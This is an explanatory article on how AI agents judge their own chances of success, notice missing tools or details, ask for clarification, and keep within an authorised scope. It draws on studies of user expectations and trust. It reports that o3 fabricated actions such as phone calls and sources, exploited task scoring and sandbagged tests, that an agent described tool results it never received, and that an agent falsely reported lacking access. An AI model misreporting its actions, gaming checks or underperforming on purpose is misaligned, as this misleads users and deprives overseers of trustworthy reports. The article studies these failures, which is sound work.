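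Passing after failing to notice a missing detail is easier to explain, because the model may have guessed the detail. If a user asks "How is the stock performance today?" without naming a company, a model might reasonably report on the S&P 500. For 33% of all the incomplete requests, GPT-4o claimed to have enough information and then passed. The test counts these as failures to notice, but in many of them the model may have filled the gap as a person would.

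Treviño and colleagues then let the models ask a person for help. On incomplete requests, Claude's success rate rose from 31% to 61% and GPT-4o's from 36% to 61%. When a tool was missing, neither model improved. When the missing tool was irreplaceable, Claude noticed the gap in 85% of cases but asked for help in only 27%, and Treviño and colleagues conclude that its decision to seek help did not follow its uncertainty. That conclusion may be unfair, because a person couldn't have replaced the tool either, for example by simulating a rocket launch. Replaceable tools are a better test, because a person could have done the job. Claude noticed the gap in 51% of those cases and asked for help in 19%.

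A model that overlooks missing tools will also misjudge its chance of success, even if its confidence was accurate in the setup where it learned. Suppose GPT-4o had stated 68% confidence on every task, which matches its success rate with a full set of tools. On tasks that lacked an irreplaceable tool, it would have been overconfident by 57 points. If one task in ten lacked such a tool, its overall success rate would be about 62%, and it would be overconfident by only about 6 points on average. A developer looking at the average could miss the setups in which the agent usually fails.

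### What the results of calls reveal

Fail-TaLMs removes the tool from the list, so the model can't try it. In practice, a tool is often listed but broken, and the model finds out by calling it. A clear error message is useful evidence, but the tool-failure test by Rabanser and colleagues seldom required an agent to act on one.

An empty tool result is hard for an agent to interpret. In mid-2026, users of Claude Code reported on its public issue tracker that Opus 4.8 sometimes described results for tool calls that had never finished. This happened when the model started several calls at once and the harness cancelled some of them after an error. The reports give no failure rate, but the circumstances are plausible. For example, if the model makes four calls and receives only two results, the text that would normally come next is still a summary of all four.

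Tool results can also hide errors. If Claude Code silently drops an invalid field and makes the edit, the result gives no sign that the model's call was malformed. The same call then fails in Pi. A tool that returns a wrong answer without an error is worse, because the agent gets no sign of the mistake unless it checks the answer another way.

### o3's invented actions

The best-known cases of an agent misreporting its actions date from April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. Davidad, an AI researcher, asked o3 where to get oatmeal. It claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to confirm how a branch of the coffee chain Blue Bottle operated, and it fabricated the details. Another user, an alternate for a Fulbright scholarship, asked about his chances of promotion. o3 told him that about a third of alternates succeed, and listed private chats and in-person question sessions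 among its sources. Mowshowitz collected both cases in his post.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found the same behaviour in its own tests. o3 made up actions it said it had taken while working on tasks, and in one case claimed to have a laptop.

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini lists web browsing, Python, file analysis and image generation among the models' tools, but not a telephone. Davidad could dismiss the claimed phone calls at once, but a claim to have run some code might well have been true, and a user would have had to check the record of tool calls to find out. Plausible false claims are more likely to cause harm than the absurd ones that drew attention, because people have less reason to check them.

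### Reward or improvisation

Two explanations for these inventions circulated that month. Lambert's begins with training. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 to use tools, which means that the model attempted tasks and training strengthened whatever behaviour earned a reward. Lambert suggested that successful tool calls may have earned a reward, and that the checking software sometimes accepted a fake call as a real one. After a few such cases, the model would have learned to keep faking them. (How rewards of this kind affect stated confidence is a separate matter.)

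The other explanation came from the commenter under Mowshowitz's post who thought o3 was confused. o3's output had claimed that it spent "a weekend" reading some documents, when the work had taken 36 seconds. The commenter doubted that this was a lie in any useful sense, because nobody would believe it and o3 had nothing to gain if somebody did. But a human given the same task might well have said it truthfully. The commenter concluded that the model was improvising, as if playing a human character with too little information about the part and filling in the details.

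Another commenter explained that a chat model continues a transcript in which a character called the assistant speaks. The assistant helps with emails, expresses sympathy and has opinions, as people do, so a remark about what it read over the weekend fits the character unless the model has been specifically trained not to make one.

The improvisation account best explains the pointless claims. Its author conceded that it was more doubtful for the phone calls and the laptop, because a user who believed those claims might be more satisfied with the answer. A third commenter was surprised that anyone still favoured confusion as the main explanation. METR had already caught o3 exploiting the scoring of its tasks during tests, and o3's reasoning had mentioned "the cheating way". If another language model had graded o3's answers during training, claims of diligent work could have raised its marks,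 which might explain even the remark about the weekend.

The two accounts can both be true. The first commenter also thought that heavy reinforcement learning might have disrupted o3's earlier training in how to behave in conversation, making it more inclined to improvise. But the accounts lead to different predictions, which a laboratory could test by training two copies of a model that differ only in how their tool calls are checked. One copy would be rewarded based on the text of its answer, and the other only when the harness's log confirmed the action. Lambert points out that the software an agent works in can always establish whether an action happened, so the second copy is feasible to train. If loose checking was the cause, the second copy should invent far fewer actions than the first. If improvisation was the cause, the two copies should behave much alike, at least on claims that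 never involved a tool.

Someone without access to the training could instead change the prompt to explain that the assistant is a language model, list its tools, and mention that it has no phone or weekends, without telling it to be honest. A steep drop in invented actions would favour improvisation. Such evidence can be disputed, as happened in an online argument about a different o3 behaviour. o3 had deliberately underperformed on some tests, and one group of researchers removed the behaviour by making the user's intentions clearer in the prompt. They took this as a sign that the model had been confused. A critic replied that one can probably always find some change that removes a behaviour and then call the model confused. The prompt test would be more convincing if whoever ran it fixed the wording in advance and also tried an edit of the same length that clarified nothing.

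It would also help to know whether the model had any internal sign, as it wrote the claim, that the claim was false. Asking it afterwards gives only a partial answer. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to confess when it had broken rules. On five tests for hallucination, the model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it admitted about 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed falsely in 11% of all cases, or about a fifth of those in which it had not hallucinated.

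These results suggest that a model can often recognise afterwards that it made something up. They don't show that it knew this while writing, since a model that was only improvising could also admit it later. Intent is easier to establish when a model states it in its reasoning. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, notes that models in experiments have stated an intention to lie and then lied, but that this is rare.

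Nobody outside OpenAI can run the training comparison on o3, so the dispute over its particular fabrications is unlikely to be settled. For a developer, the remedy depends on the explanation. Better tool descriptions should help a model that is improvising, but a model that has learned to fake tool calls for a reward needs different training, or a harness that compares its claims with the log.

### Measurements from 2026

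One Anthropic test gives a model requests that call for a tool it doesn't have, and measures how often the model avoids pretending to have it. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview did so 84.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for Haiku 4.5, the best earlier Claude model. Mythos Preview stated that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative instead of making up output. On a second test, where requests refer to material missing from the context, it scored 93.8%, compared with a previous best of 80.8% for Sonnet 4.6.

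Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.7 were 89.5% on missing tools and 91.8% on missing context. The company's system card for Sonnet 5, a smaller model, describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, the previous model in that line.

Invented tool use has therefore become much less common in Anthropic's own tests of its models. A model that scores 89.5% still fails about one time in ten when a request calls for a tool it lacks. If such requests make up 2% of a product's traffic, and the test prompts resemble real ones, about one request in 500 would end in a false claim of tool use.

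Anthropic's scores can't be compared with those from Fail-TaLMs, because Fail-TaLMs asked the models whether they had the right tools and Anthropic measured what they did without being asked. Anthropic's test is closer to ordinary use, but every prompt in it is missing something the model needs, so a model that always claimed to have no tools would score 100%. The test therefore can't catch the mistake made by the agent in Sasson's newsletter workflow, which reported no access to an inbox it could reach. A fuller test would also include prompts where nothing is missing and score both kinds together, as the AUROC calculation above does for the older models.

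Access to a tool can make a model's answers more accurate. In OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2, the share of responses with incorrect information was up to 5.8% with web browsing and 10.9% without it. These are factual errors, which may or may not involve an invented action. A single confidence level for both setups would be miscalibrated in at least one of them.

OpenAI claims that its model GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. This claim concerns missing information more than missing tools. The OpenAI system card for Astra describes monitoring the model's full trajectories inside the company, including its reasoning, to catch harmful actions. The same records would show whether the model had made the calls it reported. A developer whose harness keeps such a log can check a claim like "I ran the tests and they passed" without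 asking the agent how sure it is.

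## What users and developers expect of agents

A developer who hands the broken login service to an agent is also forecasting whether it will fix the bug, and uses that forecast to decide how closely to watch it. People can be badly calibrated about agents, just as agents can be about themselves. A developer who expects too much may let a bad fix reach the live service, and one who expects too little may spend an afternoon on a bug the agent would have fixed in ten minutes.

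Few users state this forecast as a number, so researchers have had to infer it from what people say while they work, what they would pay to use a tool, and how much they let the tool do unsupervised.

### Where expectations come from

Many people first hear about agents from the companies selling them. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) collected 102 products that companies market to ordinary users as AI agents, and sorted the advertised uses into three overlapping categories. Orchestration means operating other software for the user, creation means producing things like slides or websites, and insight means finding and analysing information. Companies advertised 98 of the products for information retrieval and 44 for recommendations, but only 36 for automation and 18 for direct control of an interface. The collection includes Netflix and Spotify's AI DJ. Someone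 who learned what an "agent" is from these products would not expect one to ask for a password and operate an interface.

A buyer can learn from an advertisement that a product is meant to make slides, but not how often the slides are usable. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which models workers who overestimate AI, suggests that practitioners who see strong benchmark results may assume the gains extend to a much broader set of untested tasks.

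People also bring habits from chatbots to agents. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, for the first time. Almost all already had a strategy for writing prompts, and the strategies conflicted. Some included as much detail as possible to get a detailed answer, while others kept prompts short because they believed the system missed details in long ones. They had learned these ideas from trial and error, friends and social media, and nobody mentioned guidance from the vendor.

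Sending only the first step of a task and planning to continue from there is harmless in a chat but can cause trouble with an agent. When some of the people Shome and colleagues studied did this, the agent took that step for the whole task and started work.

Expectations also come from the analogy with a human assistant. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf in a series of decision problems. On average, the predictions were much closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's.

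The analogy also misleads people about which abilities go together. A human assistant who can summarise a long French contract can almost certainly count its pages, but a model might manage only the summary. Models fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at others that people find hard, an unevenness researchers call a "jagged frontier". *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against it.

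### Thirty-one people and two agents

Shome and colleagues then tested whether ordinary users could get what the advertisements promised. They chose two agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Both agents could search the web and operate a computer, and both let the user take over the controls and hand them back. Most of the 31 participants used chatbots frequently, but none had used an agent. In a one-hour video session, each participant attempted two tasks while thinking aloud, with 20 minutes per task.

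Each category had one task. For orchestration, participants planned a three-day holiday, including flights and lodging. For creation, they made slides for a ten-minute talk that they would be willing to give. For insight, they looked for the best way to spend $2,000 on their personal or professional development.

Most participants completed the tasks reasonably well and liked the agents. Their average ratings on the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, ranged from 69.8 for Operator to 90.6 for Manus, both on the slides task. But 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot, and participants were charitable even when a task failed. Shome and colleagues think novelty may partly explain this. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that someone knew what the agent could do.

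They describe five barriers. One was that the agents behaved in ways users did not expect. When told to make slides, Operator repeatedly asked the user to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides. One participant didn't know that Operator had no slide-making function of its own, and thought it was asking the user to make the slides. Another barrier was that agents made choices for users without first giving them reason to trust those choices. A participant planning a holiday complained that the agent never asked whether they wanted one bed or two, or a view of the pool or the plaza.

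The agents also failed to adapt to different ways of working together. One participant asked an agent to remove a block of text from a slide and felt that this took longer than creating the other seven slides. Another participant found the progress reports almost overwhelming, while others wanted updates so that they could supervise. All of them had trouble finding the important steps in the logs.

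The last barrier was poor self-assessment. Manus searched the web but still recommended nonexistent courses to a participant who was deciding how to spend the $2,000. The participant would have preferred it to admit that it didn't know, or to link to a source that had the answer.

The study has clear limits. The participants were all new to agents and lived in the United States, and the researchers chose simple tasks they knew the agents could do. Nobody did the same tasks by hand or with a chatbot, so the study can't show how many of these problems are specific to agents. The participants used products from 2025, and OpenAI has since folded Operator into ChatGPT's agent. Shome and colleagues expect harder, less structured work to make the barriers worse, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

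### Generalising from one answer

After some use, people also judge an agent by what they have seen it do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people generalise in this way. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and were asked for their estimate again. The study collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

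For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers focused on pairs where a change was likely. They trained a small language model to predict people's reactions. It predicted a change of belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

In one of their examples, this leads a more capable model to make more errors in use. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of the three kinds. After trying model A, the user gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets every answer right. After seeing model B do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, the user assumes it can do all mathematics, gives it all 300 questions and gets 100 wrong answers. Model B can do everything model A can, but its error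 rate in use is 33%, compared with zero for model A.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by comparing the predicted expectations with the answers of eight of them. They score a model higher when people expect it to succeed where it is right and fail where it is wrong. The score also depends on how sure a user must be before relying on the model. At a threshold of 50%, right and wrong answers count equally, while at 99% a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. Four of the eight models show the pattern.

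| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at 50% and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, because people see a few good answers and expect too much of the rest.

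The reversal is small, though. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and roughly equals one minus the chance of success people would give it on those questions. That chance is about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca, a difference that could easily be noise in a sample of 500 pairs. It is more worrying that people would have given every one of these models about a 60% chance of success on the questions it got wrong. GPT-4 still led at 90%, which is close to the 91% that the developer in the earlier example needed before deploying a fix.

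These models are now several generations old. The questions came from benchmarks with short, checkable answers, and each person saw only one answer from an unnamed model before updating, so the numbers don't apply directly to agents.

In an April 2026 follow-up, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by a tool that drew diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for a correct diagram.

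The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a person would not fail that way. But the average bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, not a significant difference. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an uneven tool as long as they can see the pattern, just as they accept that a calculator can't hold a conversation. Here the pattern followed the size of the diagram and was fairly easy to spot, but the gaps in an agent's abilities are often much harder to see.

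The number of failures mattered more, though not as much as it should have. People who saw one, three or five failures bid 27, 24 and 21 cents on average. If they had expected the same failure rate to continue and cared only about average winnings, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25. They may have disliked the risk or doubted the prompts they had to write in this part of the experiment. Even so, the bids fell by 6 cents when the tool's record justified 20, and the people who had seen the most reliable tool undervalued it the most.

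### Knowing what to ask for

Expectations also affect what people think to ask for. Design researchers have long described two gaps between a person and a computer. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of getting the computer to do something, and the gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of working out what it did and whether that was right. Anthis and colleagues explain that Subramonyam and colleagues added a "gulf of envisioning" for generative AI, because the user has to write a prompt while unsure what the tool can do, what exactly they want and what will come back. For example, a developer may never think to ask the agent to reproduce the login error in a browser.

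Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that users both overestimate and underestimate assistants. Because assistants write fluently, users assume they can work out unstated goals. But users also give generic commands when the assistant could have given much more specific help. A developer who types "fix the login bug" may do both, assuming the agent will know to keep current users logged in and not thinking to ask for three possible repairs with the drawbacks of each.

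The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water, falls asleep and wakes to a flood. In a "Fantasia interaction", the system treats a prompt as a complete description of what the user wants and makes decisions the user has not yet thought about. Jo and colleagues attribute this partly to training that rewards immediate compliance and partly to the single text box, which encourages one-shot requests. The user may be satisfied at first and discover the problem later. One of Shome's participants asked for slides about bats and received photographs with little text, which only someone who already knew about bats could have presented.

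This position paper gives no estimate of how common such interactions are. Many users do know what they want, and an agent that made them reflect before every small repair would be tiresome. The main point Jo and colleagues add to the usual advice is that a clarifying question helps only if the user has an answer.

### What developers disclose

Users could form better expectations if developers published how often their agents succeed and where they fail. The *2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. Developers report capability benchmark results for only nine of the 30, according to the AI Agent Index website, and only four have a system card (a document on a system's tests and risks) for the agent itself. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because what an agent can do also depends on its harness.

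Developers disclose even less about safety. They published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no third-party testing for 23. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers share plenty about what their agents can do but withhold evidence of safety practices. Most of what they share describes product features and, like an advertisement, can be one-sided.

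The counts cover only what developers have published, which may be less than they have tested. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% had responded when the Index came out, so the counts may also miss some published documents.

### How much autonomy users grant

The best usage data are Anthropic's own figures for Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in a February 2026 study, new users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on the private wiki jc-aiwiki, the share is above 40% for users with 750 or more sessions, and the rate of interruptions rises from 5% to about 9%. These figures suggest that experienced users stop checking each action and intervene when something looks wrong.

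The trend may partly reflect who keeps using the product. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged nearly five a day. Users who found the agent unreliable had probably left by then. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, adds that some users may simply have been changing a default that required approval for every action.

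Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the median turn in Claude Code lasted 45 seconds. But these figures aren't comparable, because the first is the time a person would need and the second is the time the agent spent working. A 50% success rate is also a good reason to keep checking the agent's work.

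Later data show that users hand over some decisions much more readily than others. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions analysed in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users made on average about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Similarly, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented.

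The 97% is a poor measure of trust because many users approve requests without reading them, and so make no forecast about the action. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% caught it. However, the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing these requests with an automated check.

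### Whether experience closes the gap

These errors seem likely to fade as people get used to agents. Some of Shome's participants adjusted within the hour. One had expected to supply the source material for the slides, but found that the agent did the research itself. Shome and colleagues think some of the barriers may shrink with experience, but they expect users will still need ways to supervise an agent and recover from its mistakes.

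Anthropic's 400,000 sessions offer some support. Users rated as novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up 19% of the time and the others 5% to 7%. However, the rating measures knowledge of the task, not experience with agents, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if the script is for accounting. Claude also judged expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore have made its user look less expert.

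Users can learn from a failure only if they know what caused it. Operator often froze without an error message, and participants blamed the website, their computer's security settings or their own ignorance. Copilot users in Seymour and colleagues' study often blamed their prompts. A user who rewrites a prompt when the problem is a blocked website learns nothing about the agent's limits.

Explaining how a system works does not always help users either. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people wrote a cover letter with an assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half also learned how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but left more grammatical errors in their letters. Rismani and colleagues suspect that understanding the system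 made people trust it too much.

Even a careful user has to see many attempts to learn how often an agent succeeds. If an agent succeeds on 80% of one kind of task, a user needs to see about 60 attempts to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. At one task per working day, this takes about three months, and by then the model or the harness may have changed.

Such changes can make earlier experience misleading. The newsletter workflow that Sasson described stopped working when a different model ran it, and newer Claude models made errors in Pi's edit tool that older ones had not. The harness can also change while the model stays the same. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans ran in auto mode, in which an automated check determines which actions go ahead, unless the user had chosen another default. A developer who had learned when the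 agent would stop and ask has to learn it again.

Knowledge of the work itself remains useful after an agent is updated. A developer who understands a login service, for example, can still recognise a bad repair. To find out what the update changed, the developer can rerun the agent on a set of old bugs with known fixes. Twenty bugs are too few to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70%, but they will usually show whether a tool has stopped working.

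## How agents handle unclear requests and limits

A user who knows what an agent can do may still give it an unclear instruction. For example, a user might ask an agent that can move, rename and delete files to "clean up my project folder". The goal could be to free disk space, to make files easier to find, or to prepare the folder for a new colleague. The user may be happy for the agent to delete old files, or may expect it only to archive them. Some files may be off limits, such as raw data that nobody can collect again. The request also gives no stopping point, so the agent might stop after tidying the top level, or continue through every subfolder and rename files that the user's programs depend on.

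Suppose an agent interprets a request as asking it to delete duplicates and outdated files. It correctly estimates a 90% chance of doing that without a mistake, but there is only a 60% chance that this is what the user meant. If only the intended reading counts, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, so an agent that reports 90% is overconfident by 36 points. If there is a further 20% chance that the user meant something else but would be content with this result, the chance of success rises to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

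The agent can't find out what the user wanted by checking its work more carefully. Listing the folder will confirm that the duplicates are gone, but evidence of the user's intent has to come from earlier messages, notes in the folder, or the user.

### Asking, assuming or declining

Whether the agent should ask depends on what a question costs compared with a wrong guess. Suppose a tidy folder saves the user 30 minutes, and answering a question takes 3, including the interruption. The agent's best guess again has a 60% chance of being right. If it is wrong, someone has to undo the work and the agent has to start again. That costs 5 minutes if the agent moved files into an archive, but 5 hours if it deleted files that the user must recreate. Leaving aside mistakes in execution, these are the expected savings in minutes:

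| | Moving files to an archive | Deleting files permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Assume | 30 − 0.4 × 5 = 28 | 30 − 0.4 × 300 = −90 |
| Ask first | 30 − 3 = 27 | 30 − 3 = 27 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the agent's guess is right, asking is worthwhile when it takes less time than (1 − p) times the time a wrong guess would lose. At 60%, a three-minute question is worth asking if a wrong guess would lose more than seven and a half minutes. Before deleting the files permanently, the agent would have to be more than 99% sure of its interpretation to skip the question.

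Declining is best when a mistake would do serious harm and nobody is there to answer questions. The agent can often avoid declining by taking a reversible action, for example by archiving files and leaving their deletion until the user returns. This limits the harm of a wrong guess and gives the user a result to react to, which many people find easier than answering an abstract question.

The table assumes that the user's answer makes the request clear, but as Jo and colleagues argue, users often haven't decided what they want. If the agent still has a 20% chance of misreading the request after the answer, asking and then deleting is worth 30 − 3 − 0.2 × 300 = −33 minutes, which is worse than doing nothing. The agent would do better to show the user a list of the files it proposes to delete.

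Jo and colleagues also tried two existing methods that train models to collaborate over several turns. STaR-GATE tended to produce generic and sometimes unnecessary questions, which delayed useful help. CollabLLM often produced polished work before the user had made the main decisions. These were qualitative checks on writing, education and advice, so they don't show how often either problem occurs. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which concerns software tasks, identifies the same gap in earlier research: little is known about which missing details are worth asking about, or whether users can supply them.

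### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

If an agent reports 54% confidence, the number doesn't show whether the task is hard, which calls for care, or the request is unclear, which calls for a question. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore has the agent report two numbers at every step. Action confidence is how likely the next action is to bring the task closer to completion, given the agent's current understanding of the task. Request uncertainty is how incomplete the request seems. A score of 0 means the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent reports its request uncertainty before it chooses an action, and it must ask for clarification if the score is 0.5 or more.

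Matsnev compared this prompt with two simpler ones that request a single confidence figure. He used five models: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. Three of his five benchmarks were standard: WebShop, a simulated online shop; ALFWorld, household tasks described in text; and REAL, tasks on simulations of 11 real websites. The other two were versions of WebShop and ALFWorld in which he made half the requests incomplete, for example by removing a product's colour or shortening an instruction to "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about an incomplete request received the full version and carried on. Matsnev ran each combination of model, prompt and benchmark once on each of 100 tasks.

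The table below averages the five models' results on the benchmarks with incomplete requests. It leaves out one of the simpler prompts, which differs only in showing the agent its earlier confidence figures. A decision is correct if the agent asks about an incomplete request or doesn't ask about a complete one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the request was incomplete when the agent asked) and recall (how often the agent asked when the request was incomplete).

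| Tasks | Prompt | Correct decisions | F1 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | One number | 32% | 0.18 | 10.0% |
| Shopping | Two numbers | 49% | 0.46 | 10.3% |
| Household | One number | 58% | 0.39 | 41.2% |
| Household | Two numbers | 68% | 0.68 | 37.3% |

The second number clearly improved the agents' decisions about when to ask. But half the requests were incomplete, so an agent that always asked would be correct 50% of the time and have an F1 of 0.67. Compared with that, the household result is modest and the shopping result is poor. GPT-OSS-120B asked for clarification on about a quarter of the incomplete shopping requests and about 84% of the complete ones, the latter figure inferred from its accuracy. Perhaps a detailed request is harder to match with a product, and the model asks for help when its search fails, but that is a guess.

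GPT-5.1's results depended heavily on the type of task. On the household tasks, it asked about 48% of the incomplete requests, up from 26% with the simplest prompt, and it rarely asked without need. It also completed more tasks, 46% compared with 36%. In the shop, it asked about only 11% of the incomplete requests, and its success rate fell from 24.5% to 13.6%. A missing colour is harder to notice than a missing object or destination in an instruction to move something, because the agent can find a shirt that matches everything the user wrote.

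Average success across the five models and five benchmarks fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.8% when the agent could see its past confidence, and to 27.0% when request uncertainty was added. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution". In tasks that the agent completed only with the simplest prompt, he often found that in its failed attempts it wrote at length about whether the request was clear and then gave little thought to its action. His explanation is plausible, but each average comes from roughly 2,500 single attempts, and the 1.6-point difference could be chance. GPT-5.1's drop on REAL, from 32.1% to 19.2%, is harder to attribute to chance, although it is the largest of several comparisons he highlights.

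GPT-5.1 was also overconfident with every prompt on every benchmark, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. Part of this may be because Matsnev asked for action confidence, which assumes the agent has understood the task, but compared it with success at the whole task, which also depends on that understanding being right. This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-5.1 was also overconfident on the three standard benchmarks, where he had removed nothing from the requests.

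The choice of 0.5 as the threshold for asking also matters. When Matsnev raised it to 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked about only 4% of the incomplete household requests. A fixed threshold doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. In the folder example, a 40% chance of misreading the request justifies a question before deleting files but not before archiving them.

### Clarification in coding

Shopping and household tasks are simple compared with most software work, where a client may have dozens of requirements and mention only a few. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance platform where several of the researchers work. Each job had paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and may question another model, which plays the client and has the full requirements. When the agent has no more questions, it builds the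 software without further contact. It passes a task only if the software passes every acceptance test.

GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks with no client to ask, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when given the full requirements at the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after asking questions. Much as in the folder calculation, Luna's 49% is about what one would expect from an agent that knows what the client wants in about two-thirds of cases and succeeds in 75% of those.

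The figures for agents with no client probably exaggerate the harm. The tests require the program to start in a particular way and produce output in a particular form, and an agent that can't ask about these requirements may build something useful that the tests can't run. A real client might accept it or ask for a small change.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the agents had understood the client's answers. They gave a separate copy of each agent the same conversation and asked it 512 questions about the requirements. Depending on the model, the software met a requirement 86% to 91% of the time when the copy answered correctly, and 34% to 68% of the time when it answered incorrectly. The agents gave wrong answers about 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed, so an agent can confidently build the wrong thing even after asking the right question and getting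 a full answer.

*SWE-Clar* instructs agents to ask questions, so it doesn't test whether they would choose to. Its simulated client is also always available and never tires of questions. *ClarEval* (2026) makes short programming problems unclear by omitting information, removing a constraint or using vaguer wording. Its prompt tells the agent to ask about anything ambiguous, so it doesn't test that choice either.

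In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrote the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified to leave out information, then tested whether models could detect this, ask targeted questions and use the answers. The models struggled to tell complete reports from incomplete ones, much as most models in Fail-TaLMs overlooked missing details. An agent can recover much of the missing information if it is told to ask, but without that instruction it may not notice that anything is missing.

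### Limits as part of the request

A request includes limits as well as a goal, even when the user doesn't mention them. An agent asked to remove duplicates has failed if it removes them all but also deletes a colleague's draft, although it would pass a test that only counts duplicates. The authorised scope of a task is the set of actions that the user or operator has permitted the agent to take.

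OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes rules for handling unclear requests and limits. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added two principles for agents in September 2025. Agents should act within an agreed scope, and they should control side effects and tell the user about them.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires an agent to work within an agreed scope, which defines the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval. The product can set the scope. For example, a user who switches on automatic edits in a coding tool has agreed to edits. For a less standard task, the agent proposes a scope and waits for the user to agree. The agent must ask before going beyond the scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope has a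 time limit, and any agents the agent delegates work to must stay within the same scope.

OpenAI's rules on side effects resemble the calculation for the folder. When a user's wishes are unclear, OpenAI wants the agent to minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. The agent should prefer actions it can easily undo, and make a backup or do a trial run before any it can't. In one example, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters. The model offers to archive the emails instead, and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing. The document also gives an example of a model pursuing the wrong goal, in which a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files.

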